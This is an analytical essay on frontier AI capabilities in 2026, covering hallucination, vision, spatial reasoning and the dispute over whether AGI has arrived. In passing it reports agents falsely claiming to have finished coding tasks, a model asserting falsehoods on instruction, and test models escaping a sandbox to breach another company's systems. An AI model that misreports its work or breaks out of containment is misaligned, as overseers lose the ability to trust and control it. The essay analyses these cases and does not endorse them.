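Invented inputs do more harm in a long job than in a conversation. If an agent makes up a sales figure because it couldn't open the spreadsheet, the figure may go into a chart, then a forecast, then an email to the board, even if the agent does every later step correctly.

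Unchecked assumptions are harder to measure because an answer based on one may still be true. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. This isn't an error under their theory, since the user's meaning can't be determined from the question. A good assistant would notice the ambiguity and ask which kind of phone the user meant.

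AI agents may falsely report that they finished a task because of how they are graded. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, checks whether a fix passes its tests, so an agent that admits it couldn't fix the bug scores no better than one that submits a bad fix and says it is finished.

The rate of dishonest summaries of coding work has fallen sharply. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, puts it at 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Fable 5. Rates in ordinary use may differ from test rates. But even at 4.6%, a manager who received 50 independent summaries would have about a 90% chance of receiving at least one that was dishonest, and would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

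Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. However, it is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert something false when it judges the harm to be low. More knowledge wouldn't fix this, because the model already has the correct information.

Models can misjudge their own ideas as well as facts. In a biology exercise with expert teams, Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The model overrated the originality of small changes to existing work. A test like AA-Omniscience can't detect this fault because no answer key lists how original a new idea is.

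Some newer tests of practical work penalise hallucination directly. Artificial Analysis' version of the Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal software company Harvey, gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This is closer to how a law firm would treat an invented case in a brief.

### How people compare

People also state falsehoods with confidence. In a standard psychology demonstration, volunteers hear a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and many later remember hearing "sleep", which was not on the list. Patients with some kinds of brain damage confabulate, filling gaps in memory with events that never happened, without intending to deceive. Healthy people tend to be overconfident too. When asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of a river, for example, they usually choose one that is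 too narrow. Kalai and colleagues note that students bluff in written examinations for much the same reason models guess on benchmarks.

People also make confident errors, as when a historian misdates a treaty, and no one concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. Hallucination alone therefore can't disqualify a machine. It affects how far users can trust a system more than how many kinds of problem the system can handle.

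The usual reply is that people are better at saying where their knowledge ends. An adult who doesn't know Adam Kalai's birthday won't offer three different dates when asked. AA-Omniscience supports this for 2025 models. A system that declined every question would have scored zero and placed fourth among the 36 models tested. An ordinary adult who knew almost none of the answers, and admitted it, would have done about as well and scored higher than GPT-5.

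That comparison favors people, however. The questions are meant for experts, and most adults would have no idea how much energy coal coke contains, so they could easily decline to answer. Mistakes are more likely when someone half remembers an answer, and a model with very broad knowledge has partial information about a great many questions. A fairer comparison would give doctors medical questions and lawyers legal questions, chosen so that they could answer about as many as the model can.

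Kalai's thresholds would suit such a test. Examiners could set *t* at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 in turn and tell people and models the penalty each time. At 0.9, no more than about 10% of the answers they chose to give should be wrong. A system that matched the experts at every threshold would be as good as they are at recognising the limits of its knowledge, at least for short factual questions.

Khoja and Hiscott wrote in October 2025 that Claude models were approaching but not yet matching human rates of confabulation. They gave no figure for the human rate, and models have improved a great deal since. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 4% suggests that a leading system can now decline nearly all the questions it would get wrong, if instructed to. The reply is therefore much weaker against the best systems of late 2026 than it was against GPT-5.

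Human forgetfulness is a weaker excuse for an AI agent's false report that it has completed a task. People forget what they did last month, but an agent that has just worked on a short coding task usually still has a record of its actions in its context window, including any tests that failed.

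## Seeing and hearing

An agent that misreads a 3 as an 8 on an invoice will pay the wrong amount. In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 earned four of the ten points for vision. It got two of the four points for recognising what a picture or clip shows, two of the three for making pictures, and none for visual reasoning, which includes reading charts and matching a shape to its rotated copy.

### From pixels to tokens

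A language model works on tokens, so a picture must be converted into tokens first. In a common design, software cuts the image into squares called patches, often about 16 pixels on each side. A patch of that size has 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. A network called an image encoder converts these into another list of numbers, adds information about where the patch was, and combines information across patches. The language model then processes the results alongside the words of the question.

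An image can lose detail before it reaches the encoder. Large images produce many patches and take a lot of computation to process, so some systems shrink them first. If a system reduces a screenshot from 3,840 pixels wide to 1,280, an icon 24 pixels across shrinks to 8 pixels and fills a quarter of one patch.

The encoder's training causes other losses. Many encoders learn by matching pictures with captions, and "a dog on a beach" is a good caption whichever way the dog is facing, so this training does little to make the encoder record the direction. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research that found pairs of pictures that such encoders confuse, even though the same question has opposite answers for the two. It also cites evidence that models can answer many questions in visual benchmarks correctly without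 the picture, so a high score doesn't always show that a model sees well.

Counting is hard for a related reason. No single patch shows how many people are in a crowd, and one person may span several patches, so the model has to work out which patches belong together and avoid counting anyone twice. Kokalj wrote in *Claude Fable 5 for Vision* (June 2026) that a detector trained on a few hundred labelled images would beat any leading general model at counting. He was writing for Roboflow, which sells tools for building detectors, but the coffee-mug questions in *Humanity's First Exam* also showed this weakness in counting.

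### Was the weak point seeing or thinking?

In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott argued that the remaining failures in visual reasoning probably came from perception. Part of their evidence was how models did on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which the test-taker chooses the missing piece of a grid of patterns. The top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given text descriptions of the puzzles instead of pictures, enough to go from doing worse than most people to doing better.

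The gap is large, but whoever writes a description does some of the reasoning as well as the seeing. Someone who writes "two black triangles, pointing up" has already decided that number, colour and direction matter and that line thickness doesn't.

The other evidence came from an engineer who enlarged ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic. Models' scores fell sharply, though a person would hardly notice the difference. Doubling a grid's height and width quadruples the number of cells, so the model also has more input to keep track of. The result shows that the models didn't treat the two versions as the same puzzle, but it doesn't show whether the cause was poor vision or trouble with long inputs.

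Ramakrishnan and colleagues' benchmark, SPACE, allows a closer comparison because most of its tasks come in both pictures and text. In one task, the model has to imagine standing next to a bat and facing a book, then say in which direction an apple lies. GPT-4o scored 26.5% with pictures, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 55.5% with text. People scored 80% and 75%. The gap between GPT-4o and people was less than half as large with text, but it remained. GPT-4o also finished only 21.5% of mazes presented as text. The researchers checked whether models had misunderstood the pictures, and found that models could interpret them and do well on non-spatial tasks while failing the spatial ones.

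"Perception" covers at least two abilities, recognizing what is in a picture and working out how the scene would look from another viewpoint. The models of 2024 and 2025 were weak at both.

Khoja and Hiscott reported that GPT-4o scored 43.8% on a subset of SPACE and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, compared with 88.9% for people. The human figure matches people's average on the eight small-scale, multiple-choice picture tasks in the original SPACE paper. These include rotating solid shapes, fitting pieces into a square and remembering the order in which blocks lit up. People got only 78.5% of the rotation questions right.

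More recent models have also scored below people on other tests of these abilities. On one task in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 50.0%, while people scored about 79%. GPT-5.4 scored below people in all four groups of questions in *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), including by 23 points for perception and 41 for understanding spatial relations. The paper concludes that the main difficulty is keeping track of relations and carrying them from one viewpoint to another.

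### Imagining a room from a few photographs

In MindCube, a test from *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a model is given several photographs of one scene and is asked about things that are out of sight in the current view. For example, one photograph might show a plant, and another, taken from a different side, might show a tissue box and hand sanitiser near it. A person who sees both can easily say what is behind the plant in the first.

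Khoja and Hiscott reported scores of 38.8% for GPT-4o and 59.7% for GPT-5. According to *Spatial-TTT* (2026), people score 94.5% on the benchmark's standard subset of 1,050 questions and random guessing scores 33%. In that paper's own run, GPT-5 answered 94.5% of questions correctly when the camera had turned on the spot, but only 38.2% when each photograph showed a central object in front of a different neighbour and the model had to combine the views.

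In *SpatialBrain* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 scored 74.3%, the highest of any general model answering directly. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.2% on its own and 87.6% with software that merges the photographs into a 3D scene and answers queries about distance and direction. The software reduced its errors from 344 to 130, compared with about 58 for a person at the human baseline.

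The improvement is real but narrow, since the same software raised Sol's scores by at most 3.3 points on four other spatial benchmarks. Two small models with special spatial training also reached about 86% on MindCube, but scored lower than Sol without the software on the other four. Chollet's objection to treating task-specific skill as intelligence applies here, because a high MindCube score evidently doesn't guarantee a general grasp of space.

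| Test | Best general model in the comparison | Model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial imagery task | GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | about 79% |
| *Show, Don't Tell*, overall | GPT-5.4 | 61.0% | 87.8% |
| MindCube, direct answers | GPT-5.5 | 74.3% | 94.5% |
| MindCube, with 3D software | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 94.5% |

Small differences between MindCube scores mean little because the scores depend heavily on the testing procedure. *Spatial-TTT* reports 63.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, while *World2Mind* (2026) reports 75.1% for the same model before adding any tools.

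The table also leaves out the strongest models of late 2026. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) tested one of them, GPT-6 Astra, on 500 questions about 20 scenes. Astra scored 71.8%, about the same as the 74.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. It correctly answered more than 90% of questions about depth, height and relative position, but only 27% of those about distance. The 27% is hard to interpret without a human baseline, because people are also poor at judging distances from pictures. Still, Astra far outperforms the models of 2025 in mathematics and computer use, and it had no such lead on this test.

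### Is this video physically possible?

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that psychologists developed for infants, who look longer at events that shouldn't happen. Its short computer-generated videos show objects that may vanish, change shape, jump from place to place or pass through each other. In one set, a silver ball rolling down a path should change course if a brick is in the way and roll straight on if there is no brick. Each set has two possible and two impossible videos, arranged so that the ball's path alone doesn't show which are possible.

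On the videos whose answers Meta keeps private, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.1% and people scored 92.4%, while guessing would score 50%. The scoring favoured both the models and the people. The researchers reported each model's best run on the main set, out of about a dozen for most models, and used the best settings on the private videos. For people, they took a majority vote among three viewers, which corrects many individual mistakes. On the main set, the vote was right 96.4% of the time. If the viewers' mistakes were independent, a single viewer would have been right about 89% of the time. That is a better estimate of an ordinary adult's score, and it is still far above any of the models' scores.

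Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* still accepts new entries for IntPhys 2, but the clearest results of 2026 come from related tests. In *PhysMind* (2026), models watch objects move and predict whether two of them will touch. The clips come in pairs that look alike at the moment of prediction but differ in a hidden property of an object, which changes the outcome. GPT-5.5 got both clips right in 22.4% of pairs, slightly worse than random guessing. Reka, an AI company, also reports that leading models fail to notice when objects vanish or move without cause. It recommends requiring a model to identify the object and the moment the event occurs, because a model that only answers "impossible" can be right by chance.

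One reason may be that models often receive only a sample of a video's frames. At one frame per second, a ball that disappears for half a second may still appear in every sampled frame. Another is that models fall back on what usually happens. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for numerical answers about motion and found that they relied more on memorised knowledge than on the video. Such a model might give a typical speed for a car regardless of how fast the car in the clip was moving.

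The failure to spot a ball passing through a brick matters more as evidence about generality than as a limit on office work. Few office jobs require this skill, but infants begin to grasp the physical principles involved before they can speak.

### Finding the right button

Computer work depends more on fine detail. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) tests whether a model can find a control in high-resolution screenshots of professional software, such as engineering design or video editing programs. The model receives an instruction and has to give a point inside the right button or field, which may be tiny.

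In October 2025, a small model built for this purpose scored 52.8% (*GUI-Spotlight*, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI reported 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, all without tools that might let a model crop and enlarge the picture. These figures have no human baseline. Someone who used the software every day would probably miss very little, but most adults wouldn't know which icon in an engineering program rounds off an edge. Some of the models' misses may also come from not knowing the icon rather than failing to see it.

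Astra can do well on OSWorld 2.0 despite its 7.3% error rate on these clicks because ordinary programs have larger buttons and an agent can look again after a wrong click. If every click were this hard and the agent could never correct a miss, it would get through 30 clicks only about one time in ten.

Models have also quickly become better at reading charts. On Chartography, a test of chart recognition without tools, Anthropic reports 73.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 44.8% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 72.5% and Astra scored 71.0%. A model that can't reliably read the height of a line may still write fluently about the trend, so a user who needs exact values should give it the underlying numbers.

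Sheet music is perhaps the most demanding case, because moving a note up by a fraction of its own height changes the pitch. When OpenAI scored transcriptions of string quartets on a scale where 1 is perfect, Sol got 0.19 and Astra 0.84. These results and the ScreenSpot-Pro scores suggest that the best models have largely stopped losing fine detail. There is much less evidence of a similar advance in imagining other viewpoints.

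Video remains difficult. An agent that takes occasional screenshots can miss a warning that appears for three seconds, but watching continuously uses many tokens. If each frame took 250 tokens, an hour of video at one frame per second would need 900,000 tokens, or 90% of a million-token context window.

*Spatial-TTT* reports results on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos filmed while walking through rooms. People averaged 79.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 56.0%, but Gemini was better at estimating the size of objects (71.5% against 60.4%). People scored 100% on recalling the order in which things appeared, and Gemini scored 60.0%. An employee learning a new program from a recorded demonstration needs to recall order much more than to estimate size.

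### Speech, tone and timing

GPT-5's scores in *A Definition of AGI* were more uneven for hearing than for vision. It earned full marks for speech recognition and two of the three points for voice, which covers natural-sounding speech and conversation without long delays or constant interruptions. It scored zero on the other parts of hearing, including speech sounds, where a sample question is whether the invented words "tref" and "gref" rhyme.

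Some leading models don't accept audio. Roboflow lists GPT-6 Astra as accepting text and images and producing text. A developer can add speech to such a model with one program that transcribes what the user says and another that reads the model's replies aloud. But a transcript usually omits tone, so "That's fine" reads the same whether a customer is content or furious.

The added steps also take time. People usually start replying within a fraction of a second, whereas a chained system has to detect that the speaker has finished, transcribe the words, compose an answer and start speaking. Answering faster leaves less time for the step-by-step reasoning that makes models accurate. A system that processes the audio directly avoids some of the delay and can also use tone.

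Khoja and Hiscott suspected that companies knew how to improve sound but hadn't made it a priority. As evidence, they noted that a start-up, Sesame AI, had better voice models than the largest AI companies. If they were right, hearing would be one of the easier gaps to close.

### Does general intelligence require senses?

Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two and graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. Her AGI Score could not have exceeded 75%, even with full marks for her voice, because 25 of the other points depend on sight or hearing. That score would understate her general intelligence.

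A defender of the score can reasonably answer that it is meant for grading machines against a typical educated adult, not for grading people. But then it measures likeness to such an adult, which is different from general intelligence. The score counts sight and hearing, which Keller lacked, and leaves out touch, the sense she relied on most. *A Definition of AGI* excludes touch on the grounds that the score measures minds and not sensors, but that reason applies equally to eyes and ears.

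The definition can't as easily leave out what the mind does with sensory signals. Blind people know the layout of their homes, can work out a shortcut, and can recognise by touch an object that someone has turned over. Spatial understanding therefore doesn't depend on sight, and there is a stronger case for including it in the definition than for including sight. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that it appears throughout the animal kingdom, and that no known animal combines such advanced skill in some kinds of thinking with such profound failure at basic spatial tasks. Text versions of spatial tests, like those in SPACE, can help show whether a system lacks spatial understanding or only sight.

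A definition based on what an ordinary person can do at a computer is stricter. Such a person can check a photograph of a damaged parcel against a claim, notice that a logo is off-centre, or follow a video call. Blind employees do many computer jobs with screen readers, which speak the text and the names of buttons, and agents can work from similar text lists. Neither method helps when the information exists only in an unlabelled picture. A system without vision would not meet this definition, even if it reasoned as well as any adult.

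Poor vision can also cause more trouble than having no vision. A blind colleague who receives a photograph knows she can't inspect it and asks somebody to describe it. A model that misreads the photograph may have no indication of the error, and will describe a nonexistent dent as confidently as a real one.

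## The argument that general intelligence has already arrived

If Helen Keller could be generally intelligent without sight or hearing, then general intelligence does not require every ordinary human ability. Chen, Belkin and colleagues take this reasoning much further in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Nature, February 2026), concluding that by reasonable standards language models already have general intelligence. Of the four, Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist, and Leon Bergen works in both linguistics and computer science.

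### The case in seven steps

They start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. We credit a person with it because of what he or she says and does, without looking inside the person's head.
3. No person masters every cognitive task, and everyone makes mistakes, so general intelligence can't require universal mastery or perfection.
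4. A fair comparison holds machines to the standard we use for people.
5. Current models show more breadth and depth than we ask of any one person.
6. General intelligence is the best explanation of behaviour like that.
7. Current models therefore have general intelligence.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that "breadth" here means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and "depth" means doing well in them. The four researchers argue that a generally intelligent system needn't be perfect, master every domain, work the way a human mind does or surpass people.

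They sort the evidence into three increasingly demanding tiers and treat no single test as decisive. The first, "Turing-test level", covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the real people for human. The second tier is expert performance, including gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any person makes. Models had reached the first two tiers by early 2026.

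Step 1 is an assumption. Chen and his co-authors acknowledge that some people, like Gopnik, deny that general intelligence exists even in humans, but set that view aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Kenny Easwaran doubts that Turing would have shared the assumption. In his 1950 paper, Turing asked whether machines can think, and he used the word "intelligence" only once after the title. Even if the doubters are right, the argument could still show that models are about as general as people.

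Step 5 is more problematic. It is true of the tests we give people, but we give people very few, because practically everyone who can hold a conversation can also find the way home and remember the conversation the next day. These abilities don't go together in the same way in machines, so a model can outscore everyone on the tests we set and still fail at something we never thought to test.

### Agency and slow learning

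Chen and his co-authors concede that present models don't form their own goals, and that even coding agents generally wait for a user to give them a task. But they argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, since an Oracle of Delphi that accurately answered every question but never took the initiative would still be intelligent. They add that autonomy matters for moral responsibility, which is a separate subject.

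Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds this argument much too hasty. He suggests that general intelligence plausibly requires a system to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals when its situation changes, and pursue them adaptively. If so, he thinks, language models can't have it even in principle. That conclusion is doubtful now that models work as agents. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) mentions that in July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An oracle doesn't do that, but a model that breaks out of a test may still be pursuing the goal its testers gave it, so the incident is better evidence of adaptive pursuit than of new goals.

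The oracle example shows that something without initiative could be intelligent, but not that it could do almost all the cognitive tasks people do. One of those tasks is noticing unprompted that the rent is due, and the AI shopkeeper in San Francisco fell behind on its rent.

Critics also point out that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of text. The Nature article answers that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays as well as one who took one year. This is a good reply if general intelligence is a set of abilities, but it doesn't answer Chollet, who defines it as efficient learning. Elisa Freschi objects on Daily Nous that the difference in data is too large to be only a difference in learning speed. She thinks a baby recognises patterns, whereas a model relies on the quantity of data.

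Newer results complicate her objection. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people to learn most levels of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. A leading model can therefore learn some new things quickly after training, however inefficient the training was. To compare the model fairly with a baby, one would have to decide whether its training is more like a baby's childhood or what a baby is born with. Under Chollet's formula, the training counts against the model either way.

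### Which tasks the definition may leave out

The reply on embodiment was the most controversial. Chen and his co-authors argue that people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. They also cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. In their view, requiring a body is a human-centred bias.

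Daniel Story replies on Daily Nous that the definition was human-centred to begin with. It sets the standard by the tasks people can do, some of which involve moving about and handling things. The alien on the radio might well be intelligent, but it wouldn't satisfy that definition. Conner adds that Hawking had a body, and that the serious case for embodiment concerns getting feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it. He says nobody insists that the body be human.

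One response is that motor control isn't a cognitive task. The definition would then never have covered it, and the alien and the vat would be unnecessary. Another response relies on the word "almost". Johnson reports an argument of this kind, that nobody thinks less of human intelligence because people can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. But octopus skills were never on a list of human tasks. Anyone who removes human tasks from that list needs a rule for choosing which ones to remove, or the list may shrink until it contains only what models can do.

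The examples suggest that an ability is optional if somebody can lack it and still be generally intelligent. Hawking makes movement optional and Keller makes sight and hearing optional. In the same discussion, David Duffy compares language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, who can't form new memories. He doesn't think such conditions rule out general intelligence, so on his view memory is optional too.

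Each of these people, however, kept most of the abilities that the others had lost. Hawking could remember what he had done the week before, and Keller could walk around a room and learn where the furniture was. Their cases show that a mind can do without any one of several abilities, but not that it could do without all of them at once. A model that lacked initiative, a body and lasting memory together would have no human precedent.

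*Turing cycles* (2026), a post on a philosophy blog, criticizes the article for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because companies and forecasters attach further conditions to "AGI", such as the ability to replace workers. A reader could accept that today's models have general intelligence and still deny that they are AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it.

### Objections that more behaviour could answer

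Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short reply in Nature and a longer one online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that Chen and his co-authors confuse high benchmark scores with general intelligence. Marcus and his colleagues say the term originally meant flexible competence in new situations, while a test isolates a narrow skill under controlled conditions. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy, reportedly passed a version of the Turing test years ago by using conversational tricks on gullible judges.

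Their best example comes from medical research they cite, in which models still answered correctly when key inputs were missing, but their answers became unstable after small changes to the questions. A student who gets a question about an X-ray right without seeing the X-ray has probably picked up a clue from the wording, in which case the right answer is no evidence that the student can read X-rays.

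They also cite economic evidence, including an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That estimate is much weaker evidence because it is a forecast, and it depends on how fast firms adopt AI and what they use it for, as well as on what the models can do.

All of these are demands for more and better behavioural evidence: success on unfamiliar problems, under changed conditions and in real work. Models have since produced some of it. In February, Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models struggled with long tasks and were brittle outside selected tests. By November, leading models could finish software tasks that take a person about a week, and Astra had a nearly perfect score on games that ARC Prize had kept private. The criticism about brittleness has held up better than the one about long tasks, since even the best models in *Humanity's First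 Exam* still made mistakes on close variants of easy questions.

Their remarks on mathematics now look weaker. They dismissed AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as fast recombination of known techniques, and noted that some of those problems had stayed open because they were obscure. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that in September OpenAI disclosed an internal model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. That problem is one of the most famous questions about the equations of fluid flow, so obscurity doesn't explain why it had stayed open.

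Conner's objection belongs with these, since a system that formed sensible new goals in new circumstances and pursued them well would meet his condition. Freschi's objection partly belongs with them too, because a model that learned a language from as little speech as a child hears would answer most of it.

### Objections about what produces the behaviour

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons could do this even with photographs they had never seen. Hardly anyone concluded that pigeons reason abstractly. In a study of judgements about news sources, language models often gave the same ratings as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement,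 while the models gave firm answers.

That finding matters, but it is also about behaviour. The researchers detected a different process because the models acted differently from people when the evidence was poor. If a model became as cautious as people in those cases, the researchers would have no evidence of a different process unless they could look inside the model. Similarly, finding out whether a pigeon has the concept of a person means testing it in more and more unusual cases.

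The philosopher Tim Maudlin goes further and argues that output alone cannot establish whether a machine is intelligent. In his comments on Daily Nous, he considers a look-up table that pairs every possible input with a suitable reply. A machine using this table would pass any test taken through a keyboard, but no one would call the machine intelligent, only the people who made the table.

No such table could exist. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of 20 words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and most conversations are much longer. A model that fits on a few computers must be doing something other than storing every reply. Maudlin thinks the table's size doesn't matter, because the table only has to show that good output without intelligence is conceivable. It does show that, but he then says that language models prove an unintelligent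 system can be far smaller, which assumes that the models are unintelligent.

He has a better argument, about evidence. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a pear grew on a tree. If she learns that the shop is full of skilful imitations, the same glance is no longer enough, and it isn't prejudice against pears to look harder. We know that engineers built language models to produce text like ours, so text like ours is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a model. Probability theory puts the point exactly:

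odds after = odds before × P(behaviour | intelligent) / P(behaviour | not intelligent)

Suppose we start with even odds that something is intelligent. If fluent conversation is 100 times as likely from an intelligent being as from an unintelligent one, hearing it raises the probability of intelligence to 99%. If fluency is only twice as likely from an intelligent system as from an unintelligent one, because of training on human text, the probability rises to 67%. These invented numbers illustrate how step 4 can fail without any bias, since the same behaviour can be stronger or weaker evidence of intelligence depending on where it comes from.

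They also show that behaviour can still be strong evidence if imitation wouldn't produce it. Working out a private game without instructions is much better evidence than chatting pleasantly. Maudlin would still want to know how the machine did it, and he says the inference would be more plausible for a silicon-based alien that had evolved. On this reading, his objection means that the conclusion needs stronger evidence, not that it is ruled out.

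In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that the behaviour of language models can be explained without any appeal to intelligence, because we know that they work by statistical prediction of tokens. Vannacci argues that we have no such rival explanation for what people do, because nobody fully understands how human minds work. On this view, to establish general intelligence in a machine, someone would have to show behaviour that its known mechanism can't fully account for.

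The mere existence of a mechanism can't count against a model's intelligence. By that reasoning, people would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists one day gave a complete account of the brain. "It predicts tokens" also explains little, because it describes every language model, including the bad ones, and leaves out why one of them can prove a theorem. Bergen, quoted by Johnson, says of these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful". A detailed account of what happens inside a model could count for or against its intelligence, depending on what researchers found.

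Story's objection concerns which tasks the definition covers, so it falls outside this division. Neither evidence of the machine's behaviour nor an examination of its internals would answer it.

### Superhuman at some tasks, worse than almost everyone at others

In early 2026, Benjamin Todd argued in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI was impressively general but not yet AGI. Models knew more languages than any person and could do several hours' worth of expert programming, but they were worse than almost all humans at some everyday tasks. He compared models with skilled people because employers hire for skill.

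Todd's list was specific enough to check, and parts of it are already out of date.

| Todd's example of a weakness | Evidence by late 2026 | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple web navigation | Leading agents outscore computer science students on OSWorld's short tasks | No |
| Anything that takes more than a couple of days | Models finish week-long software tasks, but an AI shopkeeper managed rent and staff leave badly | Partly |
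| Learning from experience beyond the context window | Models can carry notes forward, but their weights stay fixed | Largely |
| Knowing how confident to be | Gemini 4 Carbon declines nearly all the factual questions it would get wrong | Much less |
| Novel research, compared with experts | An OpenAI model produced a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, but METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful | Probably not in mathematics |
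| Leading a company, compared with experts | The shop lost $62,000 in four months | Probably |

His other examples were piloting a drone, running a vending machine while somebody tries to cheat it, and playing Pokémon as well as a child. OpenAI's main test results for Astra don't cover the first two. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 casts doubt on the Pokémon example but doesn't disprove it, because its games are short and Pokémon takes days.

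The remaining gaps mostly concern time and memory, namely keeping a messy project going for weeks and getting better at it along the way. Chen and his co-authors could answer that every person is worse than almost everyone at something, and that nobody doubts the intelligence of a professor who gets lost in car parks. But the professor's weakness rarely affects his work, while learning on the job affects nearly all work, so it is hard to treat as one of the exceptions that the word "almost" allows.

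Todd rejects the idea that the raw intelligence is already there and only needs the right software around it. He thinks some gaps look like gaps in skill, and that nobody has built AGI if the software it needs doesn't exist yet. He also worries that announcing AGI early may lead people to conclude it was never a big deal, because they will see life go on much as before. That worry is a reason to use the term carefully, but it isn't evidence about what the models can do.

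### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on about this time as the moment someone created AGI, and that "it might be about this model". Axios reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Franzen reported the claim as the company's view, but Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" and irrelevant marketing term.

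Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived, and that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of his company's chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. He plainly did, though that doesn't make him wrong. A bigger problem is that Huang had already said so in March, and if AGI existed then, Astra can't have been its arrival. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when an AI could start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI," and pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable (Fortune, 2026).

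The Nature argument creates the same difficulty for Brockman. If Chen and his co-authors are right, general intelligence arrived with earlier and weaker models. Under Todd's standard, Astra doesn't qualify yet, because some of the gaps on his list are still open. Singling out Astra requires a threshold that it passes and the models of early 2026 missed. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* at least claims to have one, a definition that the consultancy had published 13 months earlier and thinks Astra now meets. OpenAI's charter offers another, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, but Astra's score of about 21% on the Remote Labor Index is hard to reconcile with that.

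In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said he had greatly admired Turing's 1950 paper for replacing a vague question about intelligence with a test that someone could carry out. His own announcement included no such test. He stressed Astra's speed at filling in forms and navigating web pages, which matters to customers but doesn't show that the work is correct.

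Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He may well be right, but a few such failures would show only that Astra's abilities are uneven, which nobody disputes. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that a high benchmark score proves strong performance on that benchmark but can't show that a system has entered a different category of intelligence. She doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, arguing that no definition is stable enough to judge by. But the lack of a stable definition is a reason to withhold judgement, since it weakens the case for either a confident "yes" or a confident "no" equally.

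### Astra and the proposed tests

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs an AGI conference and journal, compared Astra with tests researchers had proposed for general intelligence. It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

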